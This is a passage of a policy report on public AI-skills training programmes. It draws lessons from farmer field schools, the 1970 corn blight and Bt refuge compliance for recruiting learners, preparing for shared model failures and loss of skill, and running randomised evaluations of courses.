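A programme with too few places must choose between the people who will learn fastest and the people everyone else leaves out. The usual argument for choosing fast learners is that they will pass the skill on. Phillips and colleagues tested this by grouping field school programmes by whether participants had more schooling than the local average. The table shows how much participants and their neighbours differed from farmers in places without a field school.

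| Participants' schooling | Participants' pesticide use | Participants' yields | Neighbours' pesticide use | Neighbours' yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the local average | −43% | +19% | −31% | +3% |
| Not above it | −9% | +10% | −11% | +1% |

Programmes with more educated participants did better on every measure, though in the simple comparison the differences could be due to chance. After the reviewers adjusted for the crop and other differences between studies, each extra year of average schooling was associated with yields about 12% higher. But this estimate rests on 18 studies, and programmes that recruit educated farmers may also have better teachers.

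The evidence on land is inconsistent. 3ie's *Farmer field schools can improve yields, raise incomes and reduce pesticide use* reports that farmers with more land and education benefit most. In the review's own comparison, however, yields rose by 36% in programmes for farmers with less land than average and by 8% in the others. Only two studies cover the smaller farms, so neither claim about land deserves much weight.

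The columns on neighbours are most relevant to people who did not get a place. A farmer with little schooling could expect a 10% gain from attending, but at best 3% from living near an educated farmer who attended. At those rates, a school that trained 25 educated farmers would have to reach more than 80 less-educated neighbours to produce the same total gain as a school that admitted 25 less-educated farmers. The estimates for less-educated participants and for neighbours are so uncertain that the true effects could be zero. The large fall in neighbours' spraying comes almost entirely from one Chinese study, and Phillips and colleagues found no sign that such effects lasted.

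Starting with the most able people makes sense when the skill is simple and easy to pass on. A warning about cloned voices will spread through a neighbourhood whoever hears it first, and in Malawi pit planting spread further when the farmers trained first were well connected. Starting with the most able is a poor way to spread the habit of checking AI output, because checking takes practice and colleagues rarely see it done.

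Being left out is even worse for people who sell in the same market as those who were trained. A town's ten largest accounting firms may use their training to cut prices and so take clients from a one-person firm that is still untrained. If the people left out are mainly customers, they gain from the lower prices, and training the large firms first does them no harm as long as the work is sound.

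### Choices that changed who came

Programmes have changed who takes part by changing fairly ordinary things:

- Programme staff chose the participants. In a Zimbabwean programme for poor farmers, community members were supposed to select them, but staff saw them favouring relatives and friends and took over. Most of the participants then came from the poorer group.
- Staff went out and invited women. Phillips and colleagues report that field schools in India and Cambodia reached the women they were aiming for partly because staff actively encouraged them to come.
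- The course came to the learners. In Punjab, Pakistan, Ali Cheema and colleagues randomly placed training centres in some villages. Women there were several times more likely to enrol than women who had to travel to a nearby village.
- Someone filled in the form with the applicant. Eric Bettinger and colleagues (2012) had American tax preparers help randomly chosen low-income families apply for college aid. The share of high school seniors who went on to complete two years of college rose from 28% to 36%. Families who got only information about the aid did no better than the rest.
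- Trainers used the local language. Waddington and White report that this helped farmers in Indonesia to understand the course, while teaching in the national language held farmers back in Kenya and Bangladesh.
- Organisers were honest about money. Seven of the eleven studies of attendance found that people left when loans or payments they had hoped for did not come. A study of Nicaragua and Honduras concluded that farmers needed some payment for their time.
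- Rules gave explicit permission. Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson asked Norwegian students how they would respond to different university rules on ChatGPT. A ban widened the gap between men's and women's intended use, because it put off women more.

Only the Pakistani and American tax-office studies assigned the help at random. The Norwegian study measured intentions, and most of the field school evidence comes from case studies. None of the studies tested outreach for an AI course.

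Recruiting this way costs money, so a hub can train fewer people. Suppose a hub has $100,000 and spends $50 on each person it trains through online sign-up. It trains 2,000 people, of whom 10%, or 200, never went to college. If it spends another $100 per person on visits, sessions in local halls and help with forms, it can train only 667 people. If 60% of them never went to college, that is 400 people, twice as many as before. But the total number trained, which NSF requires every hub to report, would fall by two-thirds. NSF should therefore also ask how many of the people trained never went to college, or hubs will have a reason to stick with the online form.

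## Preparing for failures that hit many users at once

A programme that reaches nearly everyone also gives them the same tools and habits, so one hidden fault can affect them all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance per year of losing a tool they depend on. If the failures are unrelated, about 20 firms lose it in a typical year, and the others can help them or take on their work. If all the firms depend on one supplier, all 1,000 lose the tool at once in one year out of 50 on average, and none lose it in the other years. The average loss is the same, but no firm is left to help the others, and the years without failures make the arrangement look safe.

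### The 1970 corn blight

To produce hybrid maize seed, companies cross two parent lines and must stop the female line from pollinating itself. They used to pay crews to pull off its tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s, many companies instead used Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that leaves the tassels without working pollen. Seeds inherit cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, from the female parent. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 carried the trait. Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different pedigrees, but almost all shared this cytoplasm.

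The trait also made maize very vulnerable to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease had previously done little harm in the United States. Race T appeared in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969 and spread through the south-east in the first half of 1970, before moist winds carried it into the Corn Belt. The national harvest was about 15% below forecast, although drought caused part of the loss. Yields fell by half in some states, according to *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm* (Smith, Bubeck and Jones, 2007). Dry weather in the north and west prevented much worse losses.

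*Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Webgrower, 2001), which reprints a 1985 book chapter by Jack Doyle, describes earlier warnings. Two plant breeders in the Philippines reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was ravaging hybrids with the Texas trait. Donald Duvick, of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, knew of no such problem in the United States and suggested that the Philippine environment might be responsible. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same lines in 1963. He found no weakness because he did not have race T to test them with, and he never published the result.

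Yellow leaf blight, a related disease, later gave a clearer signal. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), a Wisconsin scientist recalls planting pairs of maize lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with the Texas trait caught the disease, while the others resisted it. Hooker isolated race T in September 1969, but the companies had already harvested the seed for 1970. His paper came out in August 1970, when the epidemic was well under way.

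Seed companies went back to pulling tassels by hand and grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Even so, the supply of resistant seed in spring 1971 met only 23% of the country's needs, according to the chapter reprinted by Webgrower. Companies sold vulnerable seed in cooler, drier states that had escaped the blight, and some farmers paid two or three times the normal price for resistant seed on a black market.

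The government also set up a common system for monitoring the disease, and county extension staff did much of the fieldwork. NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974) describes how more than 500 observers reported on 1,806 maize fields in seven states every two weeks while aircraft photographed the area. By mid-July 1971 people had found blight in 600 counties, but very few of the observers' fields, which government statisticians had chosen to represent the region, had more than a mild infection. Awareness of the monitoring also seems to have steadied maize prices.

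Bauer judged that cool, dry weather did more than anything else to save the 1971 crop. Shike recounts in *When the Corn Died* that there was enough resistant seed by the 1972 planting season, and the blight was over.

The National Academy of Sciences concluded in its 1972 inquiry that American maize plants had become "as alike as identical twins" in one respect, so whatever made one plant susceptible made them all susceptible. Most other major crops were also dangerously uniform, which the Academy blamed on "powerful economic and legislative forces". Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* summarises the Academy's recommendations, which were to grow more varieties, breed more diversity into them, and have the government collect and store more of the world's disappearing seed stocks. Six parent lines went into hybrids on 71% of the hybrid maize area in 1970,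 and the figure for 1980 was 43%. The share of wheat land planted with the six leading varieties fell only from 41% to 38%.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) disputes the usual story that breeders made a grievous error. It argues that they were unlucky and that publicly funded scientists solved the problem remarkably fast. This defence of the breeders is fair, since resistance to almost every other disease depended on genes in the nucleus. But it strengthens the case for diversity, because even the most careful breeders could not have found the weakness before there was a pathogen that could exploit it.

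Diversity helps only if it includes differences in susceptibility to the threat, though. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* points out that American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a single fungus still destroyed almost all of them because they shared a susceptibility to it.

### Why advice did not protect Bt crops

Bt crops carry genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make them poisonous to certain insects. Insects can evolve resistance to the poison, so regulators in several countries told farmers to plant part of their land with ordinary seed. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) explains that this "refuge" works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect survives on Bt plants only if it inherits the resistance gene from both parents.

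Suppose 100 million insects feed on a district's maize and one in a million is resistant to Bt maize. If every field is Bt maize, only those 100 survive, and they mate with each other and produce resistant young. If a fifth of the land is a refuge planted with ordinary maize, about 20 million ordinary insects survive as well. Nearly every resistant insect then mates with an ordinary one, and their young die when they feed on Bt maize.

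Each farmer pays the full cost of a refuge but shares the benefit with the other farmers. In an invented district of 100 farmers, a refuge costs its owner $1,000 a year in lost harvest and preserves $3,000 worth of future pest control, spread evenly over the district. The owner's share is $30, so skipping the refuge saves the owner a net $970. If everyone skips it, each farmer is $2,000 worse off than if everyone had planted one. Explaining this to farmers more clearly won't solve the problem, because a farmer who understands it can see that skipping the refuge saves money.

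US farmers' compliance with refuge requirements fell as Bt maize spread. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe 2009), a report for an advocacy group, used the seed companies' own reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In surveys, 92% of farmers growing maize protected against corn borers planted a large enough refuge in 2005, but only 78% did in 2008. The companies' switch from telephone to internet surveys may explain some of the fall. But company representatives who visited farms also found a fall, from 94% to 86%, and they had little reason to be strict with their own customers.

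Carrière and colleagues compare four countries:

| Country | Refuge rule | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Compulsory, in the grower's contract | The seed supplier, which audited farms and could refuse future sales | Growers largely followed the rules, and resistance management succeeded |
| United States | Compulsory, in the grower's contract | The competing seed companies | Poor compliance in many regions led to resistance |
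| India | Compulsory on paper | Nobody | Most growers planted no refuge, and resistant pink bollworm appeared in 2009, seven years after the crop's approval |
| Brazil | Voluntary | Nobody | Perhaps only 20% of growers followed the advice, and resistant fall armyworm caused severe losses |

Australia also had the advantages of a single supplier, a single Bt crop, and cotton growers who remembered a crisis in which insecticides had stopped working. South Africa also had a single supplier, but few farmers there planted refuges and resistance came quickly. In the United States, a farmer whom one company barred for breaking the rules could buy Bt seed from another. Worldwide, the number of cases in which resistance weakened a Bt crop in the field rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*.

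From 2009, many Chinese cotton growers created refuges by accident when they bought cheaper second-generation seed, a quarter of which grew into ordinary plants. Resistance in pink bollworm then declined. American companies now deliberately mix ordinary seed into the bag, which makes compliance automatic (Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*). The mixture works badly against some pests, because caterpillars that crawl from plant to plant can evolve resistance faster, but it doesn't depend on each farmer choosing to lose money. Dominic Reisig, an entomologist who worked on a 2026 study of American refuges, says farmers, seed companies and regulators each make decisions "that appear correct" for their own needs but together defeat the purpose of refuges (NC State University's *How Social Science Helps Keep Bugs Off Corn* (2026)).

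### Different AI models, the same mistakes

An office that checks one company's chatbot with another's may still miss errors that both make, much as a farmer in 1970 could lose three different corn hybrids to the same blight. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

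The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Both studies predate the current models, which make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain could still be similar across models.

Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 tax questions wrong. If a second model is also wrong on half of those and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, the two models will agree on 15 wrong answers. If the second model had the same 5% error rate but made its mistakes independently, they would agree on only about one. Asking the second model still helps, because its answers differ from the chatbot's on the other 35 errors. Checking the official tax table would expose nearly all 50.

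### Dependence on a few providers

In June 2025 a routine update to OpenAI's servers left ChatGPT failing for many users for much of a day. That November a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for hours. A firm that paid for both to have a backup could have lost both at once. It was hard for customers to see that the two services shared a supplier, just as it was hard for farmers to see which cytoplasm was in a bag of seed.

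Providers also withdraw models deliberately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying customers after complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models, with less than a week's warning. Windsurf's customers had no contract with Anthropic, and some may not have known they depended on it.

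A replacement model is often better on average but can still fail at a job the old one did well. A user who has kept twenty finished jobs as test cases can check for such failures in an afternoon.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from four Polish clinics, where doctors began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

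Something other than lost skill might explain the drop in the doctors' unaided detection rate. The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods. The clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate was about 25%, lower than before AI arrived, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The result justifies checking doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't justify giving up the AI.

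There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In a randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported for Anthropic in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

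Airline pilots have faced this problem for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. A bookkeeper with the equivalent problem would remember how to type figures into a spreadsheet but not notice that a total makes no sense.

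### What a course can teach

These findings lead to four habits, which a trainer can practise with learners on their own work:

- **Keep another way to do the critical jobs.** List the jobs that cannot wait two days, such as payroll. For each, write down who can do it without AI, and keep the necessary files and instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the provider.
- **Rehearse it.** Do the job with the tool switched off, time it and count the mistakes. Where errors could hurt someone, use old cases. A clinic can have its doctors look for growths in recorded examinations.
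- **Check important answers against something independent.** This means the original document, an official table, a measurement or a person who has not seen the AI's answer.
- **Report failures to a common place.** A useful report gives the date, the product and version, the task, the error and how somebody noticed it, with no client's details.

Rehearsal costs money, so it should not cover every task. If doing payroll by hand takes four extra hours at $40 an hour, one rehearsal costs $160. If the tool has a 5% chance each year of failing on payday, and an unprepared firm would lose $5,000, being prepared is worth $250 a year. That covers one rehearsal but not two, unless the second also helps staff retain the skill. Rehearsing newsletter drafting would be a waste, since the firm can wait until the tool works again.

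A reporting system also needs somebody to collect the reports. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, relies heavily on news stories, so it probably omits cases like a chatbot giving fifty bookkeepers the same outdated tax rate. State hubs could collect such reports from the advisers who already talk to small firms. They would also need an equivalent of the 1971 field visits, such as putting the same questions to the main products every two weeks. Otherwise they might not be able to tell whether a hundred complaints came from a widespread fault or from one newspaper's coverage of it.

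### What users cannot fix for themselves

A small firm can prepare for an outage, but it can't do much about other firms using the same model. Choosing a less popular product would make the whole economy slightly safer, but the firm would bear the burden alone, like a farmer planting a refuge. Telling firms to diversify for everyone's sake will probably work poorly, as Brazil's voluntary refuges did.

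| Risk | What a user or small firm can do | What only others can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer from several models | Check important answers independently | Providers can correct known errors and tell customers about them |
| An outage | Keep and rehearse a fallback | Providers can disclose which suppliers they share, and regulators can require hospitals and banks to test their backups |
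| Withdrawal of a model | Save old jobs for testing a replacement | Large public buyers can write a notice period into contracts |
| Loss of skill | Do some work unaided | Employers can allow time for it, and professional bodies can test members without AI |
| Most of an industry relying on one model | Very little | Regulators can track concentration and set limits in critical services |

Finance already has rules of this kind. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test how they would cope with technology failures and to plan how to leave a critical supplier. It also lets European supervisors inspect the most important suppliers directly, which the EPA could not do with farmers. Small accounting firms and local clinics have no equivalent rules, and applying all of these rules to them would cost more than it is worth.

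Software could build in unaided practice, much as mixed seed built in refuges. A program that reads scans could hold back its suggestion on a small, random share of routine cases until the doctor has recorded a finding. Every doctor would get regular practice without the AI, and the clinic would soon see if their detection began to slip. The program should still show its suggestion before the doctor finishes the case, so that the patient also benefits from the AI.

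## Measuring whether the programme works

A training office can test its own course by making some applicants wait and comparing them with those who go first. Few offices do this. Most count the people they reach, and they can learn little from that count about what the training changed.

### From attendance to effects on others

Training works in steps. People attend, learn something, change how they use a tool, use it well and get better results, which affects others such as clients and competitors. In 1975 Claude Bennett, who worked on evaluation for the US extension service, set out a similar ladder of steps that extension staff still use. The top step is end results, which Ohio State University's *Matching Programs and Evaluation Techniques* (2024) defines as how far clients and others "have been helped, hindered or harmed".

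| Link | What an AI programme could record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Number of different people who finished | Whether they learned anything |
| Knowledge | A scored test, before and after | Whether they act on it |
| Use | Jobs done with AI last week | Whether they would have used it anyway |
| Quality of use | A test with planted errors | Whether they are as careful on a busy day |
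| Outcomes | Marked samples of finished work, data leaks, fraud losses | Whether the training caused the difference |
| Effects on others | Mistakes that reach clients, and results at untrained firms | Effects on people nobody thought to ask |

Managers of extension programmes mostly recorded attendance, and later evaluators usually asked about practices and harvests. Effects on hired workers or families downstream got much less attention. Even harvests are hard to measure, because farmers' own estimates are imprecise and weighing enough farmers' crops can cost too much. Fabregas and colleagues therefore relied on purchases in their text-message trials. An AI programme could likewise measure one behaviour well in a large trial and estimate its value in a smaller study.

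Counting course completions can reveal little about a training programme, as Britain's figures show. The UK government wants to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, and according to its *AI Skills Boost* (2026), people had completed 1,001,147 courses by January 2026. That total covers everything from basic AI literacy to machine learning engineering and includes the staff of the companies that provide the courses. One person can be counted several times. The government says a breakdown by course would be commercially sensitive. People can finish the programme's short courses in under 20 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country*.

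The government also estimates that the programme could add over £7.5 billion a year to the economy. This assumes that training raises the output of 10 million workers, about £77,000 each, by 1%. The government calls the estimate highly uncertain, and the 1% does not come from any measurement of the courses. If the training, like the farm messages, changed the behaviour of only 2 people in 100, and each of them produced 1% more, the gain would be about £154 million a year.

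### How useless training can look good

Suppose 1,000 small firms hear about a free AI course, and half of them have an owner who is keen on AI. A year later, 60% of the firms with keen owners and 20% of the others will be using AI well, whether or not they took the course. The course therefore has no effect, but keen owners are more likely to sign up.

| | Keen firms | Other firms | Using AI well a year later |
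|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 400 | 100 | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Did not take it | 100 | 400 | 140 of 500 (28%) |

The office could truthfully report that its graduates were 24 points ahead. Adjusting for firm size and industry would not remove the gap unless these were correlated with the owner's keenness. Comparing graduates with themselves a year earlier would also mislead, because AI use is rising with or without courses.

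The office can avoid this by drawing lots among the 500 firms that sign up, then training 250 now and the other 250 a year later. Each half contains about 200 keen firms, so after a year about 52% of each half use AI well, and the office learns that the course did nothing. It must count every firm in the group to which it was assigned, including those that never turned up. If it drops them, it is again comparing keen firms with a mixture of keen and less keen ones.

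### How many people a trial needs

Cheap programmes usually bring small changes, which only large trials can detect. To compare two shares, p₁ without the programme and p₂ with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 10% to 12%, this gives

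n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

A trial with 400 people in each group, about the size of the Kenyan public agency's trial, would detect that rise only about 15% of the time. In about 18% of such trials, the trained group would do worse than the other group by chance, so the office might cancel a programme that works.

| Rise to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
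| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

The first row also applies when a course raises use by 2 points among those who attend but only half of the people invited turn up, because the average rise across everyone invited is then 1 point. It is better to draw lots among people who have already signed up, since more of them are likely to attend. An expensive course needs a smaller trial, because a rise too small to detect among a few hundred people would not justify the cost.

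*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the required sample from 3,800 to about 6,500. That seems too strict for a cheap course, where dropping something useful can do as much harm as keeping something useless.

All these figures assume that the office draws lots person by person. In a workplace, trained staff may teach the colleagues in the comparison group, which hides part of the effect. The same guidelines therefore advise researchers to assign whole groups where people influence each other. But people in one office share a manager, software and rules, so the twentieth person surveyed there adds less information than the first. The sample has to grow by a factor of

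1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed per office and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between offices. With 20 people per office and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 7,500 people in 374 offices. With a ρ of 0.2, it needs about 18,400 people in 920 offices. The Danish surveys suggest that ρ could be high for AI, because use depended so much on what the employer did.

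### Letting a lottery decide who goes first

No office can train a whole state at once, so some places have to wait. Drawing lots for the order is fairer than starting with the best-connected towns, and the places still waiting serve as a comparison group. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* includes this option, along with randomising who gets a tool and who gets encouragement to use it. The guidance covers AI systems in public services, but the methods suit training just as well.

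Suppose a hub is ready to work in 60 counties and picks 30 at random to start this year. If it surveys 100 firms in every county and ρ is 0.02, it could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 14%. But firms that know their turn is coming may put off learning, which would exaggerate the measured effect. Once the second group has taken the course, there is also no comparison group for measuring the long-term effect, so the wait should be as long as people will reasonably accept.

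TechAccess already has a phased rollout, but NSF will choose the hubs on merit, so the first ten will probably be in the best-organised states. Comparing those states with the others would repeat the mistake in the first Kenyan estimates. Instead, each hub could draw lots among people in its own state who had signed up for the same course. Ten hubs with 770 people each would together have the 7,700 needed to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. The programme's national lead could organise this.

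To measure what untrained colleagues pick up, an office can draw lots twice, first to choose which workplaces get any training and then to choose which half of their staff attend. In an invented example, 40% of staff catch a planted error in workplaces without training. In workplaces with training, 55% of trained staff and 45% of their untrained colleagues catch it. Comparing people within a workplace suggests a gain of 10 points, but compared with workplaces without training, the trained staff gained 15 points and their colleagues gained 5. In a workplace of 20 people, training therefore leads two more people to catch the error, while the comparison within a workplace suggests only one. Fabregas and colleagues found some signs of such spillovers in farmer groups.

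Measuring harm to competitors requires a different comparison. If trained firms cut their prices and take clients from untrained ones, the office can detect it only by randomly choosing which towns get the programme, then comparing untrained firms in those towns with untrained firms in the rest.

The office should test people after two weeks, six months and a year, because the effect of farm messages had mostly faded by the next season. Suppose the trained group leads by 10 points at two weeks, 6 at six months and none at a year. Its average lead over the year is about 5 or 6 points, and the office should use that figure to value the course, not the initial 10.

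### Outcomes to observe for AI

The most direct way to measure whether people check AI output is to test them with planted errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people five AI-written drafts, three with errors and two without, which made it possible to count both accepted errors and needless rejections.

An office needs to count both the errors a learner catches and the correct answers they reject. Suppose a test has 20 answers, eight of them wrong. Somebody who rejects everything catches all eight errors but shows no judgement. The office can correct for this by subtracting the percentage of correct answers rejected from the percentage of errors caught, so that rejecting everything scores 100 − 100 = 0 and accepting everything also scores 0. A learner who catches four of the eight errors and rejects two of the twelve correct answers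 scores 50 − 17 = 33. If the same learner catches six errors after the course but rejects five correct answers, the score is still 75 − 42 = 33, which means the course has made them more suspicious but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

Some people should take the test without AI suggestions, to show how many mistakes people make without relying on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI was wrong, and online participants on about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on these questions but still made some mistakes, so not every mistake in the other groups can be counted as over-reliance.

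The answer key also has to be right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images with help from an AI. They over-relied on it 15.6% of the time when scored against the original labels, but 7.8% when scored against a radiologist's independent judgement. The researchers also left ambiguous images out of the second comparison, which may explain part of the fall. An office should have someone who did not write the test check every item and remove the debatable ones.

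People look harder when they expect errors, so any such test will overstate how careful they are at work. As a check, the office could collect five finished letters or spreadsheets from each firm, remove the names, and pay a professional who doesn't know which firms had training to mark them.

Data leaks are harder to see in small firms, which seldom have software that detects them. An office could give learners an invented client file and a task to complete using a public chatbot, then record whether they paste in the client's name and account number. Counting the leaks that firms report would be misleading, since good training should make people notice and report more of them.

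Fraud losses are rare, so a trial needs many people to show whether a warning reduces them. If 1% of people lose money to a cloned-voice call in a year and a warning halves that, the trial needs about 4,700 people per group. Bank records would be better than a survey because some victims are too ashamed to say what happened. The office should compare how many people lost money before comparing the amounts, since one very large loss could outweigh all the others.

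### What self-ratings are worth

People's ratings of their own AI skills hardly predict their test scores, though collecting ratings is much cheaper than testing. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which 2,765 people rated their own AI literacy and took a test. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. At that correlation, somebody who rates themselves in the top half has about a 52% chance of scoring in the top half.

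The three studies come from one research programme, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its figures, so the exact number deserves little weight. But a separate study, *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both kinds of questions and found low correlations between the two, from 0.07 to 0.24. Some groups of teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated, so an office can't correct the ratings by subtracting the same amount from everyone's.

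Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. Questions about specific habits may work better than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-question scale on how people verify AI output, and people who scored higher were more accurate when they checked real claims.

Several tests of AI literacy exist. The test from *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) now has a 12-question version, on which the typical German-speaking adult gets eight right. It would make a cheap baseline, but it mainly measures knowledge, and a course can improve people's work without raising their scores. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that a general test did not detect what trainees had learned from a course. Questions based on job scenarios better predicted performance on some practical tasks, while the general test better predicted how well people explained their choices.

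Verí found no validated test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. An office could build a simple test by having learners set an agent to work on a copy of an invented firm's files. The marker would record how much access each learner gave the agent and whether they checked the files before accepting its report that the job was done. Giving an agent permission to delete records when it only needed to read them should count as a fail, however well the person did on the knowledge questions.

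### What current programmes have to report

TechAccess hubs must set performance metrics, feed them into national dashboards and send NSF annual reports. Reviewers will also ask whether a proposal has "measurable outcomes". NSF does not ask for a comparison group or a test of skill. Along with their counts, hubs must report the hours or dollars that firms save through AI, and they will probably get those figures by asking the firms. The firms' estimates could be wrong, since the software developers who believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down would have reported hours saved.

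Britain checks the courses in its AI Skills Boost programme more than it checks the learners. The courses had to meet a benchmark of the skills people need to use simple AI tools at work, according to Smith (2026) on the blog of Skills England, a government agency. The government says it will monitor the programme to measure the economic return more accurately, but it does not say how in its published explanation. Canada's published expectations for its courses are about how many students and teachers they will reach.

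The hubs could do better, because NSF tells them to build evaluation into their state plans. Assigning places by lottery and giving a planted-error test six months later would fit that requirement. Paying each of a hub's 770 participants $10 to take the test would cost $7,700, less than 1% of the hub's annual grant.

### When the tools change during the study

METR's (2026) follow-up trial with software developers shows how badly a changing tool can damage a study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial, people who refused to work without AI did not take part at all, and one participant finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. For the returning developers, the plausible range ran from 38% faster with AI to 9% slower.

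A trial of training mostly avoids this, because the lottery only decides who gets the course and nobody has to give up AI. Both groups also get each new version of a product at about the same time, so the comparison stays fair. People who finish a public course will use whatever version the company offers that month, so an office should record the product and version at every test. The guidelines for AI trials suggest fixing the version during a study, but that suits a laboratory better than a public course.

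The programme should also draw a new group every quarter, each with its own comparison group. Suppose 50% of trained people and 40% of untrained people pass the test in January, and by October the gap has shrunk to 3 points. If the October figures are 53% and 50%, untrained people have caught up and the course may no longer be necessary. If they are 43% and 40%, the course has probably gone out of date and needs rewriting. The test's planted errors must also change to match the mistakes current products make, with a few old questions kept for comparison.

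### Deciding in advance when to expand, change or stop

Managers who choose what counts as success after seeing the results can nearly always find something that improved. If an office compares 20 unrelated measures for a course that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). The office should therefore choose one main measure beforehand and work out how big a gain would cover the cost of the course.

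Suppose a 90-minute course costs $50 per learner, including $45 for the learner's time, and each extra person who checks AI output reliably prevents $500 worth of harm before the habit fades. The course breaks even if it adds 10 such people per 100 learners. With 1,000 people in each group, the confidence interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate. The office could then publish these rules before the first session:

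| Result after six months | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 10 points | Expand |
| The interval includes 10 points | Change the course, for example by adding reminders or halving its length, and test it once more |
| The whole interval is below 10 points | Stop, and spend the money on something else |
| Trained people make more serious errors, leak more data or reject many more correct answers | Suspend the course until someone finds out why |

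The limit of one more test matters because a weak programme could otherwise stay under revision for years. Smaller pilots should come before a large trial. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early, and a lesson that does not work for 30 testers does not need a trial with thousands. But the office has to plan the lottery before it expands the programme. Kenya spread its extension system so fast that no area without it was left for comparison.

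After expanding the course, the office should keep making a random 5% of applicants wait six months, so that it can compare them with people who have taken the course and see whether quality is falling. Pilots tend to have the best teachers, and Indonesia's field schools probably lost quality as they spread to tens of thousands of villages.
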